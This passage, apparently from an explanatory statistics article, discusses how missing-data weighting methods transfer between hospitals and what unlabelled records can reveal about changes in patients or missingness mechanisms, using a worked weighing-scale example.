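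The method adapts a model from recorded to unrecorded values under one mechanism, so it does not by itself prepare a predictor for a new hospital. It also assumes that values are missing at random (MAR). In tests where missingness depended increasingly on unobserved values, performance declined gradually, and the researchers warn that the weights can then do more harm than good. In the scale example, each recorded heavy patient should have a weight of 1.5 and every other recorded patient 0.25. But the analyst cannot estimate these weights by comparing patients who stepped on the scale with those who refused, because the weights depend on the missing value.

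### What target data can reveal

Suppose an analyst is confident that patients at the training hospital avoid the scale because of their weight, and so knows that half the patients there are heavy. A second hospital sends the records of 1,000 patients without outcomes: 300 heavy, 300 not heavy and 400 with no weight. The missing rate is 40% at both hospitals, but among patients with a recorded weight, a third were heavy at the first hospital and half are at the second. The analyst can therefore tell from unlabelled data alone that something has changed.

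They are also enough to identify the new mechanism if the analyst can assume that the patients are the same and that missingness still depends only on weight. With 500 heavy patients and 500 others, 200 patients in each group must be missing a weight. The risk for patients without a weight is then 20%.

The same records could come from a hospital with 600 heavy patients, half of whom refuse the scale, and 400 others, a quarter of whom refuse. Then 300 of the 400 patients without a weight are heavy, and the risk among those 400 is 25%, as at the first hospital. The unlabelled records are not enough to distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the mechanism. They are even less informative when missingness depends on the label, as with the accident victims who could not name their drugs, because the target data do not contain the label.

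Measuring a few more patients can settle such questions. If the second hospital could weigh a random 100 of the 400 patients, about 50 would be heavy under the first explanation and 75 under the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Waiting for the outcomes of 100 such patients would be less informative here, because 20 cases of illness are hard to distinguish from 25. But if the analyst suspects that missingness depends on the label itself, the analyst would need those outcomes.
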